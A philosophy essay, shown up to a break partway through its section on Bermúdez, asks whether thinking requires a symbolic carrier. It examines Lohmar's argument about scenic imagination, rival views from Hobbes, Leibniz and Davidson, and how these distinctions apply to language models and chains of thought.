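# Does thinking need a symbolic carrier? The argument, and its application to animals and AI systems

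## What it means for a thought to have a carrier

A symbolic carrier is a word, gesture, mental image or feeling that bears the content of a thought. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can think without one, and an everyday case illustrates the disagreement. A woman is backing her car out of the garage when the brake pedal sinks to the floor. She realizes the brakes are faulty, parks, and goes indoors to make phone calls about something else. An hour later, she decides to take the train to a meeting in the next town. By then the pedal is out of sight and nobody has mentioned the car. Her discovery in the driveway still seems to have shaped the decision, and if it did, something kept that discovery available in the meantime.

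She may have muttered "the brakes are gone" and later remembered the words. She may have imagined the drive and pictured the pedal sinking, with a jolt of fear. A note on the steering wheel could also have reminded her, if she had passed the car on her way out. Perhaps no word or picture came to her, and a change in her brain led to her choice without her noticing it. Or perhaps she always takes the train to that town, and the brakes had nothing to do with her choice.

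Dieter Lohmar, a philosopher at the University of Cologne, works in phenomenology, the study of experience from the standpoint of the person who has it. In *Language as means and as an obstacle of communication*, Lohmar (2016) describes thinking as the ability to revive an earlier cognition and use it for decisions and future actions, which closely fits the woman's case. In *Emotions as a Multi-Modal System of Representation in Non-Linguistic Thinking*, Lohmar (2016) argues that reviving a cognition takes a symbol, though not necessarily a word, and that the symbol lets a thinker keep an object in mind, draw further conclusions about it and weigh future options. He writes about humans and, more briefly, other animals, so applying his view to AI systems extends it.

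### Content, carrier and medium

The content of the woman's thought is that the brakes of her car are faulty. It has a subject, the brakes, and something she takes to be true of them. The carrier is whatever bears that content, whether a spoken or silent word, an image, a feeling or a physical state. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, similarly distinguishes a representational "vehicle", a physical state or structure with causal powers, from its content. The two can vary independently. A German driver who thinks "die Bremsen sind kaputt" has the same content in a different carrier, while one mental picture of a foot on a pedal could bear either the thought that the brakes are faulty or the thought that the shoes need polish.

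The reason to posit carriers is that a thought's content does not cause anything by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out a common view on which what someone believes is a proposition, an abstract entity that determines the conditions under which the belief is true. An abstract entity does not itself cause anyone to go to a railway station, so if the content affected what the woman did, it presumably did so through something that carried it.

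A medium is a system of carriers, such as English, mental imagery or maps, and media differ in what they can express. The negation of a map is not a map, and there is no obvious way to join two maps by "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories on which all thought consists of images or maps therefore have trouble with logically complex thoughts. The woman might well have had such a thought, for example that if the garage cannot fix the brakes by noon, then she will either take the train or cancel. Many cognitive scientists therefore assume that thought uses several media, some more like sentences and others more like pictures. A single decision could then involve more than one medium, with a picture for the pedal and words for the "either ... or".

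A person can also hold a belief without thinking about it at the time, which is called a standing belief. During her phone calls, the woman had a standing belief that her brakes were faulty, just as most people believe at any given moment that Abraham Lincoln was president of the United States. She thought about the brakes twice, once in the driveway and once before the train. The argument about carriers concerns how the content of the first episode of thinking could be available in the second.

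Some standing beliefs probably have no carrier of their own. Almost everyone believes in a loose sense that there are no elephants on Jupiter, including people who have never considered the matter, and it is implausible that a representation with that content was already stored in their heads. Jerry Fodor, who revived the idea of an inner code of thought in the 1970s, responded to this example by requiring an explicit representation only where a belief acts as a cause in a mental process.

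Fodor's restriction depends on the difference between storing a content and using it. A mechanic's report in the glove compartment stores the content that the brakes are faulty. So does the memory of an absent-minded driver who knows about the brakes but drives off anyway. Someone uses the content when a later inference or decision depends on it, and the natural way to test this is to change the facts of the story. If the woman would have taken the train even if she had discovered a faulty radio instead of faulty brakes, she stored the content about the brakes but did not use it. With animals and machines, researchers can sometimes also perform an intervention, in which they change an internal state or a written step to see whether later behaviour changes accordingly.

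### A physical state, a symbol or a language

Writers on this subject often confuse three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that thinking needs some physical state. According to Egan, most theorists of cognition think the mind works with representations, which in her sense of the term are physically realized. In the driver's case, the claim is only that her brain was somehow different after the driveway than before. Few people other than dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical, would object.

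The next claim, that thinking needs a symbol, is much stronger. A worn brake pad preserves a trace of every stop the car has made, but the wear does not stand for those stops in anyone's thinking. Lohmar holds that a carrier gets its meaning from an act of the thinker, who must also be able to produce the carrier at any time, whether or not the object is present. The word "brakes" meets this second condition because the woman can produce it in her kitchen, whereas she cannot make the pedal sink there.

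The strongest claim is that thinking needs a language. The word "language" is ambiguous here, because Fodor's inner code is structured like a language but nobody speaks it. A person can believe in such a code and still deny that anyone needs English or Japanese to think. Unless a text is clearly about the inner code, "language" is best read as meaning a public language.

If thinking requires language, it also requires symbols, and unless symbols can exist without matter, it requires physical states too. The converse does not follow. The fact that the brain must have kept a thought somehow is no reason to think that it kept a symbol, and a need for symbols is no reason to think that they are words. People make the opposite mistake just as often, concluding that a thought had no carrier because they noticed no inner speech.

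Evidence that refutes one claim may leave the others untouched. Someone who reasoned well after losing all language would refute the claim that thinking needs language, but might still be thinking in images or gestures. Someone who reported neither words nor pictures while thinking would challenge the view that thinking needs a conscious symbol, but not the claim that it needs physical states. Every computer has physical states, so we learn very little by finding them in a particular program.

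### Plato, Hobbes and Leibniz

The idea that thought is a kind of speech is at least as old as Plato. In the *Theaetetus* (English text, Perseus Digital Library), Socrates describes thinking as a conversation the soul has with itself, asking and answering, affirming and denying, until it settles on an opinion. He adds that he does not know whether this is true. The visitor in the *Sophist* (*The Complete Plato*) is less cautious and says thought and speech are the same, except that thought is not spoken aloud. Plato does not argue in either passage that thinking has to take this form.

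Thomas Hobbes came closer to an argument in the seventeenth century, starting from memory. In the passage of *Human Nature* that Linguistic DNA reproduces, he defines a mark as an object that a man sets up voluntarily to remind himself of something when he perceives the object again. His example is sailors who mark a dangerous rock they have passed so that they can remember and avoid it. The note on the steering wheel is a mark in this sense, and Hobbes counted names as marks too. In the fourth chapter of *Leviathan*, *Of Speech* in the Standard Ebooks edition, he explains that our thoughts are "apt to slip out of our memory" and that words let us recall them without fresh labour. Duncan (2012), in *Hobbes on language*, traces the doctrine through three of Hobbes's works and finds that the private use of names, as marks for the speaker, comes first, and that their public use as signs to other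 people is added in *Leviathan*.

Hobbes thought some reasoning was possible without words. In *Elements of Philosophy*, he describes a man who sees something far off and has the idea of a body, comes nearer and adds the idea of a living thing, then hears a voice and adds the idea of a rational one. The man has formed the idea of a human being without using any names. But the ideas drop off in turn as the figure walks away, so wordless reasoning, in this example at least, lasts only as long as the object is in view. *Of Speech* gives an example of what words add. A man without speech may find by study that the three angles of a triangle before him equal two right angles, but he must start again with a triangle of another shape. A man with words can see that the result depended only on there being three straight sides, and can register it for every triangle. Hobbes was stricter about counting,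 since he thought someone who never learned the number words could nod at each stroke of the clock but would not know what hour it struck.

In *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684, modern English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2004), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz described thinking in which signs entirely take the place of ideas. Someone thinking of a chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand equal sides, does not have all the parts of that notion in mind at once. They use the words "side", "equal" and "thousand" and rely on remembering that they know what the words mean. Leibniz called this "blind or symbolic thinking" and found it in algebra, arithmetic and nearly everywhere else.

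Leibniz also saw a danger in thinking with symbols. People understand the phrase "the fastest motion" well enough to argue with it, but it contains a contradiction. If a wheel turned with the fastest motion, the end of a spoke extended beyond the rim would move faster still. People can therefore use a carrier throughout a chain of reasoning without checking whether it has coherent content. The same worry now arises about machines that produce fluent text.

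### How a language model works

A language model is a program that continues a text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Brakes" might be one token, and a rarer word three or four. The program looks up a long list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen and in some large models more than a hundred. In the standard design the number of layers is fixed, so each pass takes the same number of steps however difficult the text is. Each layer first adds information from the lists of earlier tokens to a token's list, a step engineers call attention, and then transforms each list separately. The numerical states between input and output are the model's hidden activity. After the last layer, the program turns the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually with some randomness.

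Given the text "The brakes are faulty, so I will take the", the model can use attention to bring information from "brakes" and "faulty" into its processing of the last word, and it may then give "train" or "bus" a high probability. The program picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, stay the same throughout. Training adjusted them beforehand over an enormous body of text until the model predicted the next token well. Further rounds of training usually followed, favouring answers that people or automatic checks had marked as good.

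For every layer, the program stores the values that attention will need from earlier tokens, so it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Information computed at the word "faulty" can therefore still be available thousands of tokens later, without ever appearing in the text. But when a new token reaches the thirtieth layer, attention there can draw only on what the first twenty-nine layers computed for the tokens before it. A result that first emerges near the top of the stack is therefore not available to the lower layers when the model processes the next token. If the model writes the result down as a token, the whole stack can work on it, starting from the bottom layer. This is one reason why writing out intermediate text before the answer, known as a chain of thought, can help a model.

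The distinctions from the driveway example apply to a language model, with some care. Suppose a user writes that her brakes are faulty, chats about other things and then asks how to get to her meeting. Her words are still in the text, and the values computed from them are still in the computer's memory. Either could be the carrier. If she opens a new conversation, both are gone, unless other software has saved a note. The weights are closer to a standing belief, because whatever they encode about the danger of bad brakes is there whether or not anyone asks. It remains open whether any of these states has the content that her brakes are faulty, and whether the model's answer depends on that content.

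Critics who doubt this often describe the model as completing patterns. They hold that it writes "train" because mentions of broken cars tend to occur with mentions of trains in its training text, and that the content of any intermediate steps, written or hidden, plays no part in producing the answer. This is a stronger claim than saying that a model's abilities come from regularities in past data, which is true of every trained network and, to a fair extent, of what drivers know about brakes. The critics also need to show more than that the model handles signs without unpacking them, since Leibniz's mathematician does that too, although he can, or believes he can, explain the signs when he needs to. Hobbes described people who could not, and who thought they understood a speech when they "do but repeat the words softly".

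The charge depends on whether the intermediate steps affect the conclusion. Suppose the model has written that the brakes are faulty, that the car is therefore unsafe, and that the user should take the train. Someone can replace the middle step with "the car is safe" and let the model continue. If it still recommends the train, the step probably had no effect. If it now recommends driving, the step made a difference, although a determined critic will reply that past text also links safe cars with driving.

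## Lohmar's argument that thinking needs a symbol one can produce

Lohmar thinks that reviving an insight requires a symbol because the insight fades quickly. He sets out the argument in a few paragraphs that are almost the same in both of his 2016 papers and draw heavily on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology.

### What Lohmar takes from Husserl

Husserl used the word "intuition" for having something itself present to the mind, as opposed to only thinking of it or hearing about it. Seeing a banana is an intuition of an object. Seeing that the banana is ripe is an intuition of a state of affairs, which Husserl called a categorial intuition. Seeing the banana is not enough for this, since someone can stare at a yellow fruit without noticing that it is ripe. Husserl wanted his theory to cover mathematical knowledge too, but Lohmar concentrates on simple cases, such as recognizing that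 a book is green, and holds that these do not depend on language. He thinks nobody can reasonably deny that animals know the kinds and qualities of fruit.

A different sort of act connects what someone has seen with a sign. The sounds in "the banana is ripe" are only noise until a speaker uses them to mean that the banana is ripe, and a listener has to take them in that sense to understand them. Husserl called such acts meaning-giving. People notice them mostly when they are searching for words. They replace one phrase with another that is closer to what they had in mind, though they often cannot say which rule makes it fit better. Lohmar concludes that knowledge does not start out in linguistic form, because the speaker already had something for the words to fit. This is plausible but not certain, since the better phrase might only improve on a vaguer one that the speaker had already half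 said to herself.

Once a sign has a meaning, people can use it when the object is absent. Someone in the garden can say that the banana in the kitchen is ripe, and a friend who has never seen the banana can understand her and know how to check. But understanding the sentence, or even agreeing with it, does not give him an intuition of the ripe banana. In Lohmar's account, signs let people return in thought to a state of affairs without perceiving it again, and then modify that thought or draw conclusions from it.

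### The argument step by step

With these terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person can hold on to the intuition of a state of affairs only for a short time.
2. Thinking is an active treatment of what she has come to know, and it continues after the intuition has passed.
3. Thinking therefore needs something else to hold the content. This is a symbolic carrier, which gets its meaning from a meaning-giving act that builds on the intuition.
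4. The thinker must be able to produce the carrier at any time, either in outer sense, as with a spoken word, or in inner sense, as with a silent one.
5. Language meets this condition, because people can speak aloud or to themselves whenever they like.
6. Gestures, pantomime and imagined scenes meet it as well. Thinking therefore needs a symbol, but the symbol does not have to belong to a language.

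Lohmar bases the first step on reflection and does not say how long an intuition lasts. The duration cannot be fixed, because someone who keeps looking at the banana can keep seeing that it is ripe. The step is more convincing as a claim about attention. Nobody can inspect a banana, watch a competitor and consider what to do tomorrow all at once, so at any moment a person is not perceiving most of what she is thinking about.

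In the fourth step, Lohmar explains why an ordinary reminder is not enough. Hobbes's sailors had to sail back to their rock to see the mark on it, but a thinker may need her earlier discovery anywhere, so he insists that the carrier be "ready at hand all the time". Other people do not have to be able to perceive it. Lohmar regards communication as an extra feature of some media, and a medium without it can still serve for solitary thinking.

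Lohmar lists codified national sign languages, such as American Sign Language, among his alternatives to language. This is odd because they have their own vocabularies and grammars, so they are public languages that don't use sound. His argument depends on the other entries in the list, which are improvised gestures and pantomime, and imagined scenes.

### A ripe banana and a higher-ranking rival

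Lohmar says that a carrier makes three performances possible, and his main example contains all of them. He asks readers to imagine being chimpanzees in a group, then describes a scene in the first person. He pictures a ripe banana in full colour, perhaps with a slight smell, and wants to eat it. Then he imagines someone else grabbing it and eating it in front of him, and he feels disappointed and furious. But he also feels respect, because the other individual has high rank and many privileges. He thinks of snatching the banana back, becomes anxious at the idea, and fears the pain of the group's punishment.

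Retaining means keeping the same object in mind, or recalling it after an interruption. The banana the thinker wants at the beginning has to be the one the rival eats and the one the thinker considers snatching back. If each picture showed just any banana, the thinker would have no reason to be furious with the rival.

Inferring means deriving a further cognition from one that the thinker already has. The thinker has found a ripe banana and knows the rival's rank, so he can work out that the rival will take the banana before he sees it happen. Lohmar writes that such developments come to mind spontaneously, which raises the suspicion that one picture calls up the next by habit. To count as an inference, the expected outcome should depend on what came before. If the fruit were green, or the rival were a timid juvenile, the thinker should expect something different.

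Lohmar gives a clearer example in a footnote, in which someone realizes that the brakes of a car are defective and concludes, "This is dangerous." The word "this" refers to the whole state of affairs and makes it the subject of a new judgement, a step Husserl called nominalization. Lohmar adds that the thinker has to preserve how evident the first insight was, because the conclusion is only as certain as the discovery about the brakes. He believes that a feeling of certainty preserves this evidence, even when the rest of the thought is in words.

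Weighing means comparing future possibilities. In the banana scene, the thinker can accept disappointment and let the rival eat, or fight and face punishment. Lohmar doesn't say which the thinker chooses. Elsewhere he describes a method he calls "emotional calculation", though he stresses that it involves no numbers. Someone choosing a restaurant has to consider the food, the price, the travel time and the risk that every table will be full. These have no common unit, but people decide in a second by attending to how they feel about the whole. Lohmar admits that the decision is often not the best one available.

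Finding new options takes longer. In one of Lohmar's examples, a man has given in to someone aggressive and keeps replaying the encounter in his daydreams. Each replay differs slightly, until he finds a response that would have stopped the other person and that he can use next time. This example fits the idea of weighing better than the banana scene does, because the man varies his own behaviour in imagination and sees what follows.

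### Thinking in scenes

Lohmar calls the medium of these examples the system of scenic phantasma, which we can call scenic imagination in English. It consists of imagined pictures, which sometimes join into something like a video clip, and the feelings that accompany them. In the version he wrote for Breyer, Cavallaro and Sandoval (2022), *Phenomenology of Phantasy and Emotion*, he limits his claim to imagination about the thinker's real circumstances and sets aside free invention.

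In similarity semantics, scenes get their meaning from resemblance. Lohmar gives the example of a traveller who needs a taxi to the airport but does not speak the local language. The traveller mimes steering a car and running with luggage, then imitates the sound and movement of a plane taking off. The driver can understand this without having learned a code. Lohmar thinks imagined scenes work the same way for the person who imagines them.

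But resemblance often leaves open what a picture means. A picture of one triangle resembles that triangle, but it also has to be able to stand for triangles in general, a role Hobbes had given to words. In an endnote to *Leistungsvergleich von szenisch-phantasmatischem und sprachlichem Denken* (2016), which compares what scenic and linguistic thinking can achieve, Lohmar concedes that a single triangle can do this only if the thinker also has in mind the convention that its features may vary at will.

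Lohmar suggests that for less abstract ideas, the picture can be vague. An indistinct horse can stand for horses in general. He does not think this works even for "living creature", because no picture is vague enough to cover a horse, a beetle and a tree and still show anything. For more abstract ideas, people use examples from their own experience. Someone trying to think about unlimited benevolence may suddenly see her grandfather's face. But her grandfather was presumably also old, and perhaps bald, and nothing in the face shows which of these qualities she means, so only the way she goes on to use the image can settle that.

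Lohmar also proposes a wordless form of "or". Someone planning to work with a colleague who is usually cooperative but sometimes arrogant may imagine his two faces alternating or blending into each other. Lohmar cautiously suggests that we might interpret this as the logical "or". But it could equally represent "and", since the colleague is both, on different days. With an "or", ruling out one possibility leaves the other. If the planner learned that the colleague was in a good mood today and then stopped including the arrogant face in her plans, the alternating image would function partly as an "or".

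Negation is harder to represent in pictures. A green banana can represent a banana that is not ripe, but it is hard to picture there being no banana. An empty branch looks the same whether the thinker misses a banana, a bird or nothing. In another endnote, Lohmar considers the ring of rays that comic-strip artists draw around the place where something important ought to be. He says that people can use this sign in wordless thinking too, but acknowledges that it is a convention and does not arise naturally from experience, so a chimpanzee would have to do without it. Perhaps a feeling could help, since disappointment at the sight of a bare branch suits the thought that the expected banana has gone. That would still not explain how anyone could think in pictures that neither of two rivals is nearby.

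In Lohmar's theory, feelings also represent the value of things, as when the thinker looks forward to eating the banana. They represent certainty too. Someone short of money may imagine winning the lottery or working harder, but only the idea of working harder comes with a feeling of confidence. Lohmar takes this as evidence that daydreams are more realistic than their reputation suggests.

Lohmar thinks that feelings can even indicate whether an event is past or future, which pictures do not show. For example, looking forward to an afternoon with a grandchild feels different from remembering last Sunday's trip to the playground. He admits that readers may not be sure they notice the difference, and that a happy memory easily turns into the hope that the event will happen again. His other examples are less persuasive. He says that fear can only concern the future, but people are often afraid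 that they left the stove on this morning. In the 2022 version, he connects shame with past actions, though he has just described someone feeling shame about an act of disobedience they have only imagined.

Lohmar thinks that scenes, unlike words, are poorly suited to representing other people's false beliefs, invisible things such as God, or causality in general. But he thinks they are better than words for complicated social situations in which many things happen at once, because a sentence can relate only a few items at a time.

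### Symbols and traces

The argument is weakest at its third step. If someone uses an insight after the intuition has passed, something must have preserved its content, but it need not have been a symbol. Lohmar's own cat illustrates the problem. In *Probleme im szenisch-phantasmatischen System und Konflikte des szenisch-phantasmatischen mit dem sprachlichen System* (2016), he recalls that the cat used to settle on his keyboard while he worked. One day he had a cold and used peppermint oil, which apparently stung the cat's eyes. Afterwards, whenever he put the closed bottle on the desk, the cat would blink and then walk away, although there was no noticeable smell.

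Lohmar thinks the painful experience was returning in the cat's imagination. But a conditioned reflex would produce the same behaviour. The sting may have changed the cat's nervous system so that seeing the bottle now made it blink, leaving a trace of the experience but no symbol for it. The bottle itself cannot be a carrier in Lohmar's sense, because the cat could not produce it. If the cat had separately learned which drawer the bottle was in, and left the room as soon as Lohmar opened that drawer, a simple reflex to the bottle would not explain its behaviour. The case for an imagined sting would then be stronger.

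Lohmar could reply that such a trace is not enough for thinking, because it acts only when something triggers it. A thinker has to be able to recall the banana when none is around, combine it with what she knows about the rival and try out several endings. That is a good reason to require more than a reflex, but not to require a symbol she is aware of, as Lohmar seems to do when he says that she must produce the carrier in inner or outer sense. His argument does not rule out that her brain could reactivate a state, combine it with others and arrive at a decision without her noticing.

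Symbols also depend on traces. The woman with the faulty brakes produced no symbol for them during her phone calls, but something must have enabled her to produce the right words or picture afterwards. Everyone therefore has to accept that a trace can store a content. At most, the argument shows that a thinker needs a symbol when she uses that content.

A further difficulty comes from Husserl. Azul Tamina Katz, in her chapter for Breyer and colleagues, traces how he gave up the idea that imagination works by means of an inner image. Someone who looks at a photograph of a banana sees the photograph and through it thinks of the banana. According to Husserl's later view, someone who imagines a banana is directed at the absent banana itself, as if it were there, with no image in between. But then the imagined banana does not seem to be a symbol for anything, and she may be able to renew an insight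 without a symbol.

The best answer is probably that imagining a banana differs from thinking something about one. Lohmar says that an imagined scene does not by itself determine whether it concerns the past, the present or the future. The thinker can use the same scene to remember yesterday's banana or to plan for tomorrow's, and she can be wrong about either. This use might make the scene a symbol. However, Lohmar mostly uses words as his example when he explains meaning-giving acts, so it is rather unclear what such an act would add to a picture.

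### Feelings that nobody can summon

Feelings do not easily meet the requirement that a thinker be able to produce a carrier at any time. Lohmar notices this himself, writing that people can "produce" emotions when the situation is absent, but adding in brackets "although not arbitrarily". A person cannot, for example, feel confident about winning the lottery just by deciding to.

Whether feelings can be carriers depends on what it means to produce one. If the thinker must be able to bring the carrier about at will, feelings do not qualify. Many imagined scenes would not qualify either, because worries keep people awake and memories of violence return to victims uninvited. If the carrier only has to be able to occur without the object, feelings qualify, but so do flashbacks, and meeting the condition no longer shows much about what the thinker can do. A reading in between fits Lohmar best.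 He holds that emotions need an imagined object or event, so a thinker can produce a feeling indirectly by calling up a scene, much as a person can make her mouth water by thinking of a lemon.

On this reading, it helps that feelings are involuntary, because if a person could decide how confident to feel about each plan, she could learn nothing about the plans from her confidence. Words allow a speaker to call an outcome "nice" or merely "unavoidable", but Lohmar says that a person has no choice of expression in scenic thinking. This lack of choice also makes feelings look less like symbols and more like symptoms. A fever indicates an infection without anyone having given it that meaning, and Lohmar does not explain why a surge of anger is different.

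A thinker can also mistake one feeling for another. Lohmar describes someone who finds his bicycle tyres flat and then arrives at the office, where his colleague Peter greets him with a broad grin. He is instantly certain that Peter did it, although he had heard children laughing in the bushes near the bicycle. He has mistaken his dislike of Peter for evidence. Lohmar acknowledges that, in general, the strength of a wish can distort how certain something feels, but he points out that thinking in language has the same weakness, because it too relies on feelings to represent how much things matter.

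### What makes it the same banana

Retaining requires the thinker to recall the same object, not just a similar one, and resemblance cannot guarantee this. If two ripe bananas hang on the branch, a picture of one resembles the other just as well, but a thinker who has promised one of them to an ally needs to know which one it promised.

Lohmar says that daydreams, unlike dreams at night, respect the identity of objects, causality and the order of events. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how they do so. In an endnote to the *Leistungsvergleich* chapter, he considers the objection that many people in parallel universes might share one person's face and history, and dismisses it as a fiction that no real experience supports. This suggests he thinks that looks and history together are enough to identify someone. They probably are for most people. Bananas from the same bunch are a more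 ordinary problem than parallel universes, since they look alike and have had much the same history.

In discussing traumatic memory, Lohmar argues that a person may come to remember an assault as something that happened to somebody else, because this is easier to bear. The altered memory can still teach her whom to avoid, so Lohmar thinks it preserves the essential core of the experience. But it misidentifies the victim. Lohmar accepts that scenic thinking does not always obey the rules of logic, and he suggests that these rules are mainly demands made by a community whose members talk to one another. If so, a wordless thinker could retain a useful lesson from an experience without continuing to think of the same object.

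Perhaps which banana the thinker has in mind depends on how her thought arose. She means this banana because her memory comes from an encounter with it, even if she could not tell it apart from its neighbour. Lohmar could accept this, but he would then be relying on a causal trace in the performance for which he introduced the symbol.

### The private-language objection

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein raises a problem about signs that only one person can understand. He imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. Nobody else can check the entries, and the man can only go by his impression that today's sensation is the same as last week's. Whatever seems right to him will therefore count as right, and Wittgenstein concludes that it makes no sense to speak of being right here. Scenic imagination seems vulnerable to the same objection,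 since nobody else can see the scenes.

Lohmar replies in a single endnote. He writes that symbols a solitary thinker chooses for himself are not a private language, because they have no communicative function and so are not a language at all.

This is right about the word "language", but Wittgenstein's problem is about correctness. If a thinker uses a certain image to mean "good", there should be a difference between using it correctly next week and only believing that he does. Denying that the image is part of a language does not create that difference.

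There is a better answer for scenes about ordinary objects, because the thinker can check them against experience. If he pictures the banana in the left-hand tree as ripe, he can go there and bite into it. If it is hard and bitter, he learns that he was wrong without another speaker telling him. Such checks help much less with the symbol for "good", or with the image of a grandfather that represents benevolence, because no single experience would show the thinker that he had started to use the image for something else. Lohmar's system also depends least on resemblance in these cases.

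### The age of language

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that people could think without language, not that they do. Lohmar (2016) takes up these two questions in separate chapters of *Denken ohne Sprache*. He relies mainly on self-observation to support the claim that people do think in scenes. He also mentions animals, including rats whose brain activity, in his view, shows them replaying a maze, and offers an argument about human evolution.

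According to Lohmar, language is at most about 120,000 to 150,000 years old. His evidence is the hyoid, or tongue bone, which he says is large in modern humans and small in monkeys and Neanderthals. But he thinks *Homo erectus*, who appeared 1.8 to 2 million years ago, must already have been able to think about the past and plan for the future. For most of the time since, then, our ancestors thought without language, and he suspects that we have kept their way of thinking.

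Lohmar calls the evidence hard, but he cites no study for the date of language or for the comparison of the bones. His reasoning also has a gap, because his own list of media includes American Sign Language, which people can use without a tongue bone. The bone could therefore at best show when humans began to speak, and they might have had a language of gestures long before. When he presented the theory again in 2022, he introduced it without mentioning the bone.

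The date may matter less than he suggests. If Neanderthals could speak, language might be several hundred thousand years older than he says, but *Homo erectus* would still have lived without it for more than a million years. His case would be weakened more if *Homo erectus* did not need symbols to plan, for instance because its members copied skills from one another and responded to what was in front of them. The six steps do not depend on when language began or on whether *Homo erectus* needed symbols.

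Lohmar also believes that wordless thinking is the more basic kind. In *Non-Linguistic Thinking* (Lohmar 2017), he holds that language usually just expresses a deeper level of thought, and in one of the earlier papers he says that it "translates" what we have already decided. He finds this the most attractive of three views. The other two are that real thinking takes place only in language, and that linguistic and wordless thinking run side by side without influencing each other. His argument about carriers doesn't favour any of the three, because it implies that a spoken sentence and an imagined banana are equally good ways to hold on to a thought.

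## Three rival answers: public sentences, an inner code, no medium at all

Some philosophers think Lohmar requires too little for thinking, and others think he requires too much. Donald Davidson held that a creature without a public language has no thoughts, and José Luis Bermúdez holds that such a creature cannot think about its own thoughts. Jerry Fodor accepted that thoughts have carriers but placed them in the brain, where the thinker cannot hear them or call them up. Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin doubt that thinking about an absent object is a reason to posit any carrier.

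### Davidson on belief and error

Davidson sets out his view in the essay *Rational Animals*, collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). He uses "thoughts" to mean propositional attitudes, which are beliefs, desires, intentions and other states whose content a sentence can express. He borrows an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. Malcolm thinks we can rightly say that the dog believes the cat went up that oak tree.

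Davidson asks which belief this is. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and it may be the tree the cat climbed last time. With people, such descriptions pick out different beliefs. The woman with the faulty brakes may believe that her car is unsafe without believing that the oldest car in her street is unsafe, because she may not know that hers is the oldest. It is hard to imagine what the dog could do to show which description fits its belief. Davidson also doubts that a dog could believe anything about a tree without believing a good deal else, for example that trees grow, need water and can burn. He has no fixed list in mind, but he thinks a belief has its particular content only because of its place among many other beliefs.

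This makes trouble for retaining. Lohmar's chimpanzee has to keep the same banana in mind, and Davidson would want to know under what description. But the trouble may lie in our vocabulary. A dog could sort trees in a way for which English has no word, perhaps as things that cats vanish into. Davidson concedes that these points suggest only that there is probably not much thought without language. To show that there is none, he offers a further argument:

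1. Desires, intentions and all other propositional attitudes depend on beliefs.
2. To have beliefs, a creature needs the concept of belief, and with it the idea that a belief can be false.
3. Only a creature that communicates in a language can have this concept.
4. A creature without language therefore has no propositional attitudes.

Davidson supports the second step with an example. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, and not just startled, he has to notice that what he believed a moment ago was false, which is a belief about a belief. For the third step, Davidson uses an analogy with surveying. Someone bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but not its distance, because that requires a second bearing from another place. Davidson thinks that two creatures who respond to the same object, and to each other, arrive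 at the idea of how things really are in a similar way, with language as the baseline between them.

Davidson puts the word "argument" in quotation marks and admits that he does not know how to show that communication is the only source of the idea of objective truth. The second step is doubtful too. Adina Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* that the argument has a false premise on each reading of "concept of belief". Its premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, which makes the argument invalid. On a demanding reading, a believer must be able to think about beliefs as such. But most three-year-olds fail the standard tests of whether a child understands that someone else has a false belief, and it would be strange to conclude that they have no beliefs, especially since they already talk. In the section *Davidson's Master Argument*, Roskies finds a less demanding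 criterion, a grasp of objectivity, in both *Rational Animals* and the earlier essay "Thought and Talk". An animal that corrects its mistakes might have some grasp of objectivity.

Davidson would not accept self-correction as enough for belief. A chimpanzee that bites into a hard banana and moves to another tree has changed its behaviour, but it may not have compared what it believed with the facts. He allows that a creature with no beliefs can tell colours and tastes apart, learn from experience and react to new things as it did to old ones.

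Donald Weiss, whom Davidson quotes, describes a harder case. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone, without language. He finds a metal that his fire does not soften. He tries again more slowly, paces, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much larger fire and succeeds. Arthur seems to have kept the problem in mind, worked out that the fire was too cool and considered what else he could do. Davidson calls Weiss's wording question-begging, but he agrees that the case depends on whether Arthur was surprised. If he was, he had thoughts, including thoughts about his own beliefs. But Davidson suspects that only speakers can be surprised in this sense, so it is unclear what a creature without language could do to convince him that it thinks.

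Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads Davidson as a sceptic who denies only that we could ever confirm that wordless creatures think. That position would be easier to defend, but it fits his essay poorly. Davidson compares the dog with a heat-seeking missile. An uninformed observer might have no better explanation of the missile's path than that it wants to destroy a plane. He would be justified in saying so, but he would still be wrong. The essay ends by claiming that only communicators are rational. In a chapter of Soboleva (2016), *Das Denken des Denkens*, Johannes Haag compares Davidson with John Perry, who counts a creature as a thinker even if it has no concept of itself. Haag finds that both theories fit the same observations, so observation may not settle whether wordless creatures think.

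Davidson's thesis is about who can have beliefs, so it is also not quite about carriers. He denies that each thought needs its own sentence, and sees no reason to believe that people can think only what they can say. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes his conception of belief as non-representational. So no sentence about brakes has to cross the woman's mind when she decides to take the train. She can have the belief because she can express many thoughts and interpret those of other people. This does not explain what kept the belief available while she was on the phone.

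Gauker (2026), who studied under Davidson, thinks basic linguistic communication can rest on imagistic cognition. If so, something like Lohmar's scenes may come before language and help make it possible. Davidson could answer that a creature with images still lacks beliefs until it begins to communicate, but then the creature would have to learn its first words without believing anything about them.

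Weighing raises a separate problem, because it often concerns a particular time. Florida State University course notes headed *Donald Davidson* connect his essay with Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it tomorrow. The feelings Lohmar describes do not help much here, because dread may show that a beating is still to come, but it feels much the same whether the beating is due tomorrow or on Thursday.

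### Bermúdez on thinking about thoughts

Bermúdez accepts that creatures without words think. According to Butterfill (2004), in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, his book *Thinking without Words* (2003) aims to explain what the thinking of animals, infants and early hominids is like. But Bermúdez argues that their thinking does not include thinking about thoughts, which he calls intentional ascent.

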